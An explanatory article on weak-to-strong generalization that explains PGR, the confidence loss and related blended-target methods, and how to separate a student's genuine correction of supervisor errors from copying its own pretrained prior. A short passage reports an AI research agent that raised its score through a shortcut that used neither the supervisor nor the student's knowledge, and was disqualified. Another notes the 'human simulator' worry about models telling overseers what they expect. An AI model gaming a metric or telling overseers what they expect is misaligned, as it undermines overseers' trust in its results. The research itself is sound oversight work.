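# Measuring whether self-trusting students fix supervisor errors or copy their own priors

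## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model trains on the answers of a less capable model and ends up more accurate than that model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and built the experimental setup that later researchers adopted. The less capable model is called the weak supervisor, and the more capable model is the strong student. The supervisor's predictions serve as training labels, the answers that the student learns to give.

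When a student beats its supervisor, the weak labels may have carried enough information, despite their errors, for the student to work out what the task required. Or the student might have given the same answers before it saw any labels. Both cases can produce the same accuracy, but they support very different conclusions about whether weak supervision works.

### A small model in place of a human supervisor

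Developers steer language models largely through human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI were concerned with models whose outputs people can no longer judge. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, no reviewer can reliably tell whether the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run.

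Experimenting directly on people who supervise a more capable system is difficult, because people who cannot check the system's answers cannot score them either. The OpenAI team therefore studied a smaller version of the problem, in which a small model replaces the person and a large model replaces the more capable system. The experimenters have an answer key, so they can score both models.

Training rewards the student for reproducing the weak labels, mistakes included. With unlimited data, a naive fit to those labels should produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor, with exactly the same accuracy. The reason to expect the student to do better is pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should already have some internal representation of whether code does what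 the user asked for. On this view, the labels only need to get the model to use what it already knows. Researchers call this elicitation, and it can also be done by prompting.

Later theoretical work also attributes much of the student's success to pretraining. In the synthetic experiments in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student whose pretraining had left it poorly aligned with the task never surpassed its supervisor. A well-pretrained student quickly surpassed its supervisor, but its error rate then rose back toward the supervisor's as training continued.

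If elicitation is the right account, the student already had the knowledge behind its better answers, and the supervisor's labels show it which knowledge the task requires. That could help the student a lot, but a sentence of instructions might help just as much.

### Three rounds of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples for a particular task, which changes the model's weights. The setup has three rounds of fine-tuning, followed by a test on items that none of the models trained on.

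In the first round, Burns and colleagues created the supervisor by fine-tuning a small pretrained model on correct labels, then collected its predictions on separate examples. For their language tasks, they split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept examples that shared a question or a passage in the same half. Otherwise, the supervisor would label items whose answers it had already seen, and the weak labels would overstate its real ability.

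In the second round, a large pretrained model, the student, trains on the other half of the data, with the supervisor's predictions as its labels and no access to the correct answers. A soft label records the supervisor's probabilities, for instance 0.7 for "correct" and 0.3 for "incorrect". A hard label keeps only the most likely answer, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same label. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for 22 language datasets, which they converted into yes-or-no questions, and for predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer. For chess puzzles, they used the move the supervisor rated most likely as a hard label.

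On the language tasks, they replaced the student's usual output layer, which scores every word in its vocabulary, with a two-way output that started with the pretrained model's weights for "0" and "1". The student therefore has an answer to each item before the first training step, determined by which digit the pretrained model rates as the likelier continuation. This matters for the attribution problem because training starts from those answers and adjusts them.

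In the third round, the researchers fine-tune the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, which represents what the strong model can do when poor supervision doesn't hold it back. Measuring the ceiling requires an answer key, which experimenters have in the laboratory but would lack in the real version of the problem. The ceiling is also a reference point more than a hard limit. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that supervisors have knowledge their students lack, and concluded that a student that made full use of it could exceed earlier estimates of the ceiling.

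### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues condensed the three accuracies into one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

PGR is the student's improvement over the supervisor divided by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. If the supervisor is right on 70% of test items, the student on 76% and the ceiling on 85%, the student has gained 6 of a possible 15 points, so its PGR is 6/15 = 0.40.

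A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the ceiling. The score can also fall outside that range. With the same supervisor and ceiling, a student at 67% would score −0.20 and a student at 88% would score 1.20. The score also depends on the ceiling's accuracy. If the strong model had reached 90% when trained on correct labels, the same six-point gain would give a PGR of 6/20 = 0.30.

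With plain fine-tuning on weak labels, Burns and colleagues got positive PGRs for almost every pairing of models. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On the chatbot responses, students usually recovered about a tenth. In chess, PGRs ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to above 0.40 when supervisor and student were closer in size. On the language tasks, the team also tried a confidence loss, which mixes the student's own predictions into its training targets. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. A self-trusting student is one whose training targets give weight to its own predictions, as they do here.

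Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the same setup and score. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for training methods that would maximize PGR. On a dataset of preferences between chat responses, two human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days. When Anthropic tried the agents' most effective method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement.

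### The same score from a prompt alone

Zero-shot prompting is the simplest way to get an answer from a pretrained model. The user describes the task and adds the item, without giving solved examples or changing the model's weights. For a set of science questions, Burns and colleagues told the model it would see a question and a proposed answer, and asked for a 1 if the answer was correct and a 0 otherwise. The strong model's prompted prior on an item is its prediction under such a prompt before any training on weak labels.

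Suppose the strong model behind the 76% student also scores 76% when prompted before training. The student's PGR is still 0.40, because the formula doesn't include the prompted model's score. But the prompted model would also have a PGR of 0.40, even though it has never received a label from the supervisor. The student's six-point lead over the supervisor may therefore reflect no learning from the supervisor at all.

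Training on weak labels can even make the model worse. If the prompted model scores 79%, the student's PGR of 0.40 still looks respectable, although training has lowered the model's score by three points. Burns and colleagues found something similar in chess, where the pretraining data had included many games. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model did zero-shot. On seven of the language tasks, they also compared prompting with fine-tuning, using correct labels for both. Prompting gave poor results for most model sizes but improved steeply with scale, and for the largest models a prompt with five solved examples rivaled fine-tuning on many tasks. They caution that the pretraining text probably contained many of these tasks in some form, and conjecture that this helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning.

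Some methods in the 2026 experiment also drew on the student's own knowledge. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes one high-scoring method that relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions. It transferred well to checking math solutions, with a PGR of 0.75, but made results worse on code, where the zero-shot predictions were much weaker. Another agent got its score without using the supervisor or the student's knowledge, after finding that the most common answer to each math problem was usually right. Anthropic disqualified that entry, but its gains would have counted toward PGR like any other entry's.

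A student can reach the ceiling without a supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) describes an algorithm that searches for a set of labels that meets two conditions. The pretrained model must be able to predict each label from all the others, and the labels must not contradict one another, for example by marking two different answers to one math problem as correct. Fine-tuning the model on these labels matched fine-tuning on correct labels on a test of common misconceptions and a test of checking math solutions. In the weak-to-strong setup, that is a PGR of about 1.

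The same experiments show why a low prompted score is weak evidence that a student learned its answers from the supervisor. Even with a highly optimized prompt, zero-shot accuracy on the three main benchmarks was often no better than random guessing, yet the models matched the ceiling on two of the three without any outside labels. A prompted score can therefore be far below what a model is capable of. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports a comparable case with a supervisor, in which Llama 2 70B scored far lower zero-shot on two sets of math problems than it did when it learned from a weaker model's demonstrations. If a student scores 76% and its prompted version only 55%, the supervisor may deserve credit for the difference, but fine-tuning on almost any reasonable labels might also have brought out the same answers by showing the model what kind of question it faces.

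Some evidence suggests that supervisors pass on knowledge. Goel and colleagues trained students across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, and measured how far each supervisor and student agreed beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Students gained more on tasks where the two models differed more. The team attributes this to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model is right about things the other gets wrong. This is plausible, but the correlation does not show whether a student that differs from its supervisor gains by learning what the supervisor knows. It may instead gain because it was already right on many of the supervisor's errors and training didn't change those answers.

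Total accuracy cannot separate these cases because it does not show which items a model gets right. Suppose the prompted model and the trained student each get 76 of 100 test items right. If they get the same 76 right, training has corrected none of the prompted model's errors. They could also share as few as 52 right answers, in which case training has corrected 24 errors and introduced 24 new ones, but the PGR is 0.40 in both cases.

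A good measurement therefore has to record, for each item, whether the supervisor, the prompted model, or both were wrong. It has to separate the student's right answers that depend on the content of the weak labels from those the model would have given when prompted and those that any suitable fine-tuning would have brought out. It also has to identify the wrong answers where the supervisor was right and the student kept a mistake it already made when prompted. A self-trusting student is clearly at risk of such errors because its own predictions help set its training targets.

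## How a student's own predictions enter its training targets

A self-trusting student's own predictions help set its training targets, so some targets favor the opposite answer from the supervisor's. How often this happens depends on the mixing rule and on how confident the student and supervisor are.

### A blended target with a fixed prior

Take an item with a yes-or-no answer. Let w be the supervisor's probability for "yes", and let p be the strong model's probability for "yes" when it is only prompted. The blended target is

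target = (1 − α)w + αp

The weight α runs from 0, where the student trains on weak labels alone, to 1, where it trains only on its own prompted answers. In this simplest version, the researcher computes the prior p once, before training, and uses the same value throughout.

Training usually minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. Training therefore teaches the student to answer "yes" on an item when the target is above 0.5 and "no" when it is below 0.5.

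Suppose the supervisor leans toward "yes" with w = 0.8 and the prompted model leans toward "no" with p = 0.3. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55, which keeps the supervisor's answer. With α = 0.7, it is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45, which reverses it. To find the weight at which the answer switches, set the target to 0.5 and rearrange:

(1 − α)(w − 0.5) = α(0.5 − p)

α = (w − 0.5) / ((w − 0.5) + (0.5 − p))

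The switching point is the supervisor's share of the two models' combined confidence, where a model's confidence is how far its probability is from an even split. Here that is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If both models favor the same answer, no value of α reverses it.

Accuracy doesn't appear in this formula. If the prompted model had given "yes" a probability of 0.05, its answer would still be "no", but the switching point would fall to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.45) = 0.4. A weight of 0.5 would then reverse the supervisor's answer. That might be reasonable if the model were right on 95% of the items where it is this sure. If it is right on only 70% of them, it should have given "yes" a probability of 0.3, and the supervisor's answer should have stood. An overconfident prior therefore reverses the supervisor's answer more often than its accuracy justifies, including on items where the supervisor is right.

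The format of the weak labels matters for the same reason. Rounding the supervisor's 0.8 up to a hard label of 1 raises the switching point from 0.6 to about 0.71, because rounding removes the supervisor's uncertainty from the training target but leaves the student's in.

### The confidence loss

The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced follows the same pattern, with two changes. It uses the student's current prediction, which changes during training, and it rounds that prediction to 0 or 1. If f is the student's current probability for "yes" and h is the rounded, or hardened, version, the loss is

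loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

where CE is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and a target. This sum equals the cross-entropy against a single blended target, (1 − α)w + αh, so h simply takes the place of p.

Instead of rounding at 0.5, the team set the cutoff separately for each batch (the items processed in one training step) so that exactly half the items got h = 1. They had balanced their datasets so that about half the correct answers were "yes", and the cutoff builds that knowledge into the targets. This made little difference for most models and datasets but helped significantly in a few cases. With this cutoff, h can differ from the answer the student rates as more probable. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 in a batch where the median is 0.7, then h = 0. With w = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the target is 0.4, even though both models give "yes" a probability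 above 0.5.

The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first 20% of training. Its final value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Reaching 0.5 has a consequence that follows directly from the formula:

- If h = 1, the target is (1 − α)w + α, which is at least α and therefore at least 0.5.
- If h = 0, the target is (1 − α)w, which is at most 1 − α and therefore at most 0.5.

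Once α reaches 0.5, the target is never on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's hardened prediction, whatever the weak label. The target can be exactly 0.5 only when α is 0.5 and the supervisor is completely certain of the other answer. At α = 0.75, the target is at least 0.75 if the student's hardened prediction is 1 and at most 0.25 if it is 0.

An item's weak label can still make the student less sure. If the student predicts 0.95, the supervisor's label is 0.2 and α is 0.5, the target is 0.6. But the label cannot reverse the hardened answer without the influence of other items. All items share the same model weights, so labels on similar questions can change the student's prediction on this one. The batch cutoff also depends on the other items.

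This limit applies early in training. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained for two passes through the data. For the largest students, α would reach 0.5 after about 13% of training, or 27% of the way through the first pass. The student would therefore first train on nearly three-quarters of the items after their own labels could no longer reverse its answer.

### The 2023 result and a test on open models

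Median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80 at the largest gap between supervisor and student. Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn the intended task without copying the supervisor's mistakes, and they found that students trained with the confidence loss copied fewer of them.

Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with plain fine-tuning. The loss also gave little benefit, or did harm, on some datasets where larger models scored lower than smaller ones even after training on correct labels.

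The research group EleutherAI tested the loss with Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) as the supervisor and Llama 3 (8 billion) as the student. The loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. Two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 for the average effect and 0.079 for the typical effect, so a loss with no real benefit could plausibly have produced the same pattern. EleutherAI roughly estimates that these models are in the size range where OpenAI had also seen little effect. The test is therefore weak evidence for a small benefit at this scale, and it provides little evidence about the gain at the largest gap between supervisor and student.

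### Fixed and moving predictions

If the training target uses a fixed prior, a researcher can list in advance every training item on which the target will reverse the supervisor's answer. That list changes during training if the target uses the student's current predictions instead. These predictions may come from pretraining at first and later include what the student has learned from the weak labels, so a student that keeps trusting itself is not necessarily trusting its prompted prior.

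The following table shows how much the choice matters for an item with w = 0.8. The student's prediction starts at 0.3 and moves to 0.6 after training on other items. The first three rows use α = 0.5, and the third rounds with a simple cutoff of 0.5.

| What the student contributes | Target when the student is at 0.3 | Target when the student is at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior of 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
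| Current prediction, unrounded | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Current prediction, hardened | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Product with the weak label | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Hardening has the largest effect in both directions. It turns a mild "no" into a target that reverses the supervisor, and once the student leans toward "yes", it pushes hard toward "yes". This speeds up learning if the student's early lean is right, but reinforces the mistake with each pass if it is wrong.

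Including the student's unrounded prediction in the target weakens the push from the weak labels but keeps its direction, provided the software treats the target as a constant at each step. Cross-entropy pushes the student in proportion to the difference between the target and the student's current probability, f. If the target gives weight α to that probability and the rest to the weak label, w, the difference is (1 − α)(w − f), compared with w − f in plain training on weak labels. If the software instead accounts for the target's dependence on the student, the extra term penalizes uncertainty, as EleutherAI notes, and pushes predictions away from 0.5 toward whichever answer the student already favors.

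The last row of the table is the product loss, which Burns and colleagues also tried. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

target = wf / (wf + (1 − w)(1 − f))

The product loss multiplies the supervisor's odds by the student's to get the target's odds. If the supervisor favors "yes", the target is therefore above the student's current probability of "yes", however firmly the student favors "no". Repeated training on one weak label can eventually reverse the student's answer, which can't happen under the confidence loss once α reaches 0.5. But a confident student moves slowly. At f = 0.05, the target is only 0.17, compared with 0.8 in plain training. In preliminary experiments on two language tasks, the product loss consistently beat plain fine-tuning but did much worse than the confidence loss. The team thought it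 might still suit text generation, because the target for one item doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the confidence loss to several supervisors. The student estimates a distribution of opinion from all the supervisors' labels and its own predicted answer, which is treated as an extra label whose weight grows during training. Other methods choose either the weak label or a self-generated one for each item instead of blending them.

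The predictions a student starts with can also vary. The students in the 2023 experiments had an answer to every item before training. In the code that Burns and colleagues later released, which they say doesn't use exactly the paper's settings, the output layer starts at zero, so every prediction starts at 0.5 and the student has no answer until it has trained on some weak labels. By default, α stays at or below 0.05 for the first tenth of training, then jumps to 0.5. This code therefore feeds back predictions that the weak labels have already shaped, and a researcher using it would need to measure the prompted prior separately.

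### Bootstrapping for noisy labels

Mixing labels with a model's own predictions is older than weak-to-strong generalization. Reed, Lee and colleagues used it in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014) to train image classifiers when some of the labels were wrong. Soft bootstrapping mixes each label with the network's current probabilities, while hard bootstrapping mixes it with the network's most likely class.

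They reasoned that a wrong label will usually conflict with the labels on similar images. As the network improves, it can give less weight to labels that don't fit, which makes it better at spotting further errors. They also warned that a learner too skeptical of its labels could become a "delusional agent".

Hard bootstrapping did far better than ordinary training on handwritten digits with deliberately corrupted labels, while soft bootstrapping did only slightly better overall. For recognizing emotions in faces, ordinary training reached 85.3% accuracy, soft bootstrapping 85.6% and hard bootstrapping 86.8%.

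Reed and colleagues gave the network's own predictions much less weight than the confidence loss does. On the digits, the best settings corresponded to α = 0.05 for the soft version and 0.2 for the hard version. Each label put all its weight on one digit, so the labeled digit always kept at least 80% of the target. The network's prediction could reduce that digit's share but could not give another digit more weight.

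The predictions also came from a different source. Their network had first trained on the noisy labels alone, so when it disagreed with one label, it was largely drawing on what it had learned from the others. A strong student also brings knowledge and mistakes from pretraining, so it may disagree with the supervisor for reasons unrelated to the weak labels. The supervisor's errors are also harder to detect because, as Burns and colleagues note, a weak model's mistakes depend on the item, unlike uniform label noise. If the supervisor misjudges a whole class of similar questions, the wrong labels will agree with one another, and a consistency check won't expose them.

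### Mixing two biased sources

More data does not necessarily solve this problem. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that training on a mixture of two biased sources does not, in general, give a consistent estimator, which is one that converges to the correct result as the amount of data grows.

Their argument relies on the assumption that a language model's answers are a mixture over hidden "concepts", such as different personas it could adopt. They assume that the strong model has the right distribution of answers within each concept but uses the concepts in the wrong proportions, while the supervisor has the right proportions but makes errors within the concepts. The learner is given outputs from both models on the same distribution of questions, but not the concepts or the correct answers for the intended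 task. The proof also requires the distributions to have a known mathematical form.

For tasks with numerical answers, a student can minimize its squared error against the weak labels plus a weighted squared error against the strong model's original outputs. Completing the square turns this sum into a single squared error against a weighted average of the weak label and the original output, plus terms that training can't affect. With unlimited data, the student converges to the same weighted average of the two sources' mean answers, and its error is that weighted average of their biases.

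A small example shows why tuning α is not enough. Suppose the correct answer to one question is 10, the supervisor's average is 8 and the strong model's is 13. Giving the strong model's average a weight of α = 0.4 produces a blend of 10. On another question the correct answer is also 10, but the supervisor's average is 8 and the strong model's is 9. The same weight gives 8.4, and no blend can exceed 9. More examples would make the averages more precise without moving them closer to 10.

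This doesn't conflict with the high PGR that the confidence loss achieved. The proof covers numerical answers and a fixed second source, whereas the confidence loss uses predictions that change during training. Somerstep and colleagues say the intuition carries over to their model of text, but the proposition doesn't cover that case. Also, on a yes-or-no question where the correct probability is 0.9, a student that settles at 0.6 is badly biased but still gives the right answer.

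They also describe a procedure that is consistent under further assumptions. It takes the proportions of the concepts from the weak labels and the answers within each concept from the strong model, so each source supplies only the part it gets right. They consider this method idealized and say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, but they tested a simplified version by teaching GPT-4o mini a persona. They grouped the strong model's own outputs into clusters, picked the cluster closest to the weak labels and fine-tuned the model on it. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy, while training directly on the weak labels made it less accurate. The strong model produced every answer in the chosen cluster, and the supervisor's labels determined only which cluster was chosen.

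## What counts as correcting an error and what counts as copying a prior

In the persona experiment by Somerstep and colleagues, both models contributed to the result, but accuracy alone could not show how much. The same problem arises with a single answer. If a student answers "no" where its supervisor answered "yes", it may have learned to do so from the labels on similar items, or it might have answered "no" anyway.

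### Two definitions and two tests

In error correction, the student learns from the weak labels to correctly answer an item that the supervisor gets wrong. In prior reproduction, the student's answer matches the prompted prior because training preserved that prior. A reproduced answer can be right or wrong, and it can agree or disagree with the supervisor.

Both definitions are claims about why the student gave an answer, so testing them means asking what it would have answered if something had been different. One test replaces the weak labels with uninformative ones, for example by shuffling them among the items. This keeps the format and the share of "yes" labels but breaks the link between labels and items. The other test keeps the weak labels but starts from a model whose prompted answer to the item is wrong. For a right answer on an item the supervisor gets wrong, the results combine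 as follows:

| | Still right if the prior had been wrong | Wrong if the prior had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after training on uninformative labels | Error correction | Both sources were necessary |
| Still right after training on uninformative labels | Neither source was necessary | Prior reproduction |

Suppose the correct answer to the earlier item, with w = 0.8 and p = 0.3, is "no". With α = 0.7, the target is 0.45, which is on the correct side of 0.5. Replacing the label with an uninformative 0.5 would give a target of 0.36, which is still "no". Replacing the prior with 0.7 instead would give 0.73, which is "yes". The right answer in this item's own target therefore comes from the prior.

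A student can only correct an error by learning from the labels on other items, because the item's own weak label is wrong. Researchers can't observe this in a finished student, so they have to retrain it with altered labels or an altered prior, or find a substitute for retraining.

### Imitation, coincidence and chance

Imitation means the student gives the supervisor's answer because it has learned to predict the supervisor. Burns and colleagues warn that this can happen when the weak labels contain systematic errors that are easy to learn. They relate it to an older concern in alignment theory about the "human simulator", a model that learns from human feedback to say what a person would say instead of giving its own best prediction. On a yes-or-no item that the supervisor gets wrong, imitation produces a wrong answer, so it can't be mistaken for correction. When the supervisor is right,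 imitation and prior reproduction can both give the right answer.

A student can also match its prior by coincidence. Goel and colleagues point out that if two models are each right on 90% of items and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of items. On yes-or-no items, they will also share a wrong answer on another 1%. A student that learned everything from the weak labels could therefore still match its prior on 82% of items. When the student and its prior are both accurate, frequent agreement between them is weak evidence of copying.

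Fine-tuning also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so an answer that is close to an even split can flip from one training run to the next. On a yes-or-no item, flipping a wrong answer always makes it right. The two tests therefore have to compare many runs. If a student gets an item right in nine runs out of ten with the weak labels and in three out of ten with shuffled labels, the content of the labels made a difference. If it gets the item right in five out of ten with either set of labels, a right answer in any one run was luck.

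### When either source would have been enough

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on an item, but the prior and a self-trusting student are both right. If a second student trained on the weak labels alone is also right, then the first student didn't need the extra weight on its own predictions. The second student may not have learned the answer from the weak labels, though, because it started from the same pretrained model and could have kept that model's answer.

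To show that the labels were enough, a researcher would need a student that started with the wrong answer and still ended up right. Even then, the original student had two sufficient sources for its answer, so removing either one would not have changed it, which philosophers call overdetermination. It makes sense to credit such an item to neither source. The item counts toward the student's lead over the supervisor, and therefore toward PGR, but not toward the student's lead over the prompted model.

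### A model with no single prior

The definition of prior reproduction assumes that the model has a prompted answer, but that answer can depend on trivial details of the prompt that don't change what the model knows. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues give an example from Llama models in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but if the prompt ends with an extra space, it continues with "1300KM from Spain". Llama models usually process a space as part of the word that follows it, so a separate space in their training text mostly came before a number.

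If a model answers "yes" under one reasonable wording of the prompt and "no" under another, a student's "yes" matches one prior and departs from the other. The definition therefore has to specify a prompt. With a fixed blended target, this is the prompt that produced the p in the formula. With the confidence loss, the student's starting answers may differ from those it would give to a written instruction, so a prompted prior is only an approximation of them.

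When reasonable prompts produce different answers, it makes more sense to treat the prior as the proportion of prompts that produce each answer than as a single answer. If six out of ten prompts produce the right answer before training and the trained student gives it every time, the labels may have determined which of two already available answers the student gives. This contributes less than teaching the student something new, but shuffled labels might not have had the same effect.

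### Labels that teach the format or the task

Labels can help a model even when they contain no information about the right answers. Shrivastava and colleagues put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. Four such examples raised accuracy over zero-shot prompting by about 10 percentage points on checking math solutions and about 13 on recognizing common misconceptions. For choosing the better of two chat responses, one example with a random label did almost as well as several with correct labels.

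A student that improves in this way on its supervisor's errors has not corrected them in the sense defined here, since it would have given the same right answers with uninformative labels. But on the math task, accuracy with random labels stopped at about 61%, while correct labels raised it to about 68%. On a task of predicting a blog author's gender, the model did clearly worse with random labels than with zero-shot prompting.

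*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly separates recognizing a task, which includes knowing the possible labels, from learning which inputs go with which labels. Reversing every label in a prompt, so that "positive" becomes "negative", destroys this mapping but leaves the set of labels intact. The study also examined attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information between positions in the text. The heads involved in recognition overlapped much more across tasks than those involved in learning the mapping, which suggests the distinction corresponds to something inside the model.

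Labels can also determine which of several questions a model answers. In the mathematical model of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, pretraining finds the direction in the data along which the relevant concept varies, but not which end of that direction corresponds to which label. The weak labels supply this single bit of information, because one orientation fits them better than the other. The wrong orientation would reverse all of the student's answers.

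*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a theory in which the student has to learn more from the labels. Pretraining has narrowed the target direction down to a small set of dimensions, so the student starts with useful knowledge but no finished answer to copy. It has to find the direction within that set using the weak model's outputs. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as s^1.5, where s is the number of dimensions in the set, and doesn't depend on the much larger number of input dimensions.

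In both theories, training on shuffled labels would not have produced the student's right answers where the supervisor was wrong, so those answers count as error correction. A claim of correction should still specify what the student learned from the labels. If it learned only which task to perform, a better prompt might have had the same effect.

Burns and colleagues report a result that is hard to classify. On a subset of their language tasks, they used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe averaged 72% accuracy, or 78% when they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels. Fine-tuning the full model on correct labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the activations. But they didn't test uninformative labels, so the improvement could have come from the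 content of the labels or from practice with the format.

### Right where both sources were wrong

If the supervisor and the prior are both wrong on a yes-or-no item, they gave the same answer, and a student who answers correctly cannot have copied either. These items can therefore provide evidence of error correction, but the student's correct answer has other possible explanations.

Random change can produce right answers on items that both sources got wrong. Suppose both sources are wrong on 100 items and right on 500, and training flips 10% of the answers at random. The student gains ten right answers in the first group, which might look like correction, but loses 50 in the second. Practice with the format can also produce right answers in the first group. So can the batch cutoff in the confidence loss, which sometimes sets a target that contradicts both models.

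### How a student can correct mistakes it was trained on

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) show in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* how training on wrong labels can teach the right answers. They call this effect pseudolabel correction. A pseudolabel is a label that comes from a model or a rule and may be wrong.

In the experiment, the supervisor is a crude rule for deciding whether a movie review is positive. It counts the words "incredible" and "horrible", picks the label that goes with the more frequent word, and gives no label if they tie. The rule would misjudge "It's incredible that anyone paid to see this." But it labels some paraphrases of that review correctly because they contain "horrible" instead.

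Now suppose the student tends to give a review and its paraphrases the same answer. If the misjudged review has three correctly labeled paraphrases, calling all four positive contradicts three weak labels, while calling all four negative contradicts only one. The student therefore fits the weak labels better by getting the review right than by copying the supervisor's mistake.

The expansion condition states how widespread such connections must be. Take all the reviews that are really negative and that the rule labels, and separate those it labels correctly from those it labels wrongly. Let U be any sufficiently large set of correctly labeled reviews on which some possible student is right and also consistent across paraphrases. The condition is

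share of wrongly labeled reviews with a neighbor in U > c × share of correctly labeled reviews in U

where a neighbor is a paraphrase and c measures the strength of the expansion. If c is 0.8 and U contains half the correctly labeled reviews, more than 40% of the wrongly labeled ones must have a neighbor in U. A student that is right on U, and gives neighbors the same answer, is then right on those wrongly labeled reviews as well.

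This leads to a limit on the student's error. Let e be the supervisor's error rate on one class of reviews and d the rate at which the student disagrees with the weak labels there. For a student that is fully consistent across neighbors, and whose d is not too high,

student's error ≤ d + e(1 − 1.5c)

Without expansion, c is 0 and the limit is d + e, which holds for any student. If the student disagrees with the labels exactly as often as the labels are wrong, then d = e, and the limit is below the supervisor's error only when c is above two-thirds.

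Lang and colleagues estimated c at 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. Their student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained model that turns text into numerical representations. A tighter version of the formula limited the student's error to 5% on negative reviews and 37% on positive ones. The rule mislabeled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, and the student mislabeled 4% of them in the worst of five runs. On positive reviews, the rule's error was 33% and the student's was 35%. The theory predicted which class would show correction. But this is one small experiment, and the heuristic search for the weakest expansion could have missed a worse case.

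Correction of this kind depends heavily on how the student represents the text. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", match the rule perfectly and correct nothing. Better representations come from pretraining, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* traces their effect in real language models. The experiment used hundreds of pretraining snapshots from two models of about 7 billion parameters, and trained a linear output layer on each with labels from a model of about 1 billion. Students built on later snapshots beat the supervisor, but those built on the earliest ones did not. Pretraining explains the difference, since every output layer learned only from the weak labels.

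This account does not explain the role of the prior. Lang and colleagues' linear classifier started training with no answers of its own to copy, but a language model already has answers before fine-tuning. The formula applies to the finished student regardless of how it got its answers. A student can therefore satisfy the limit either by correcting the supervisor's errors or by keeping answers that were right before training.

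The formula is also of little use for self-trusting students, because trusting their own predictions tends to make them disagree more with the weak labels. On the negative reviews, the student disagreed with 12% of the labels, so the simple version above gives a limit of about 9%. At 25% disagreement, the limit would be about 22%, twice the supervisor's error, even if an excellent prior had made the student more accurate.

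The theory suggests that a prior would matter most when the supervisor mislabels a review and all its paraphrases. The labels on neighbors then can't correct the mistake, so a right answer is more likely to have come from the prior.

### The argument that copying is harmless

Developers may reasonably ask why any of this matters if the answers are right. Their argument runs:

1. The purpose of training on weak labels is to get right answers to questions that the supervisor can't answer reliably.
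2. A right answer is equally useful whether it came from the labels or from pretraining.
3. Where the student overrules the supervisor, its prior is right more often than the supervisor is.
4. Preserving the prior on those items therefore improves the result, and nothing is lost.

Wen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. When asked which of two blog posts a man wrote, people were right about 60% of the time. A model that used its own labels reached 80%, the same as with correct labels, while prompting it with the human labels did not bring out its full ability. The team also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with self-generated labels. On average, it matched a version trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

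*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) turns the argument into a training method. Using questions with known answers, it trains the strong student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. On new questions, the student trains on its own label when it is predicted to be correct and on the weak supervisor's label otherwise. The student copies its own prior deliberately here, which is sensible if the predictions are accurate, including on new and harder questions where no one can check them.

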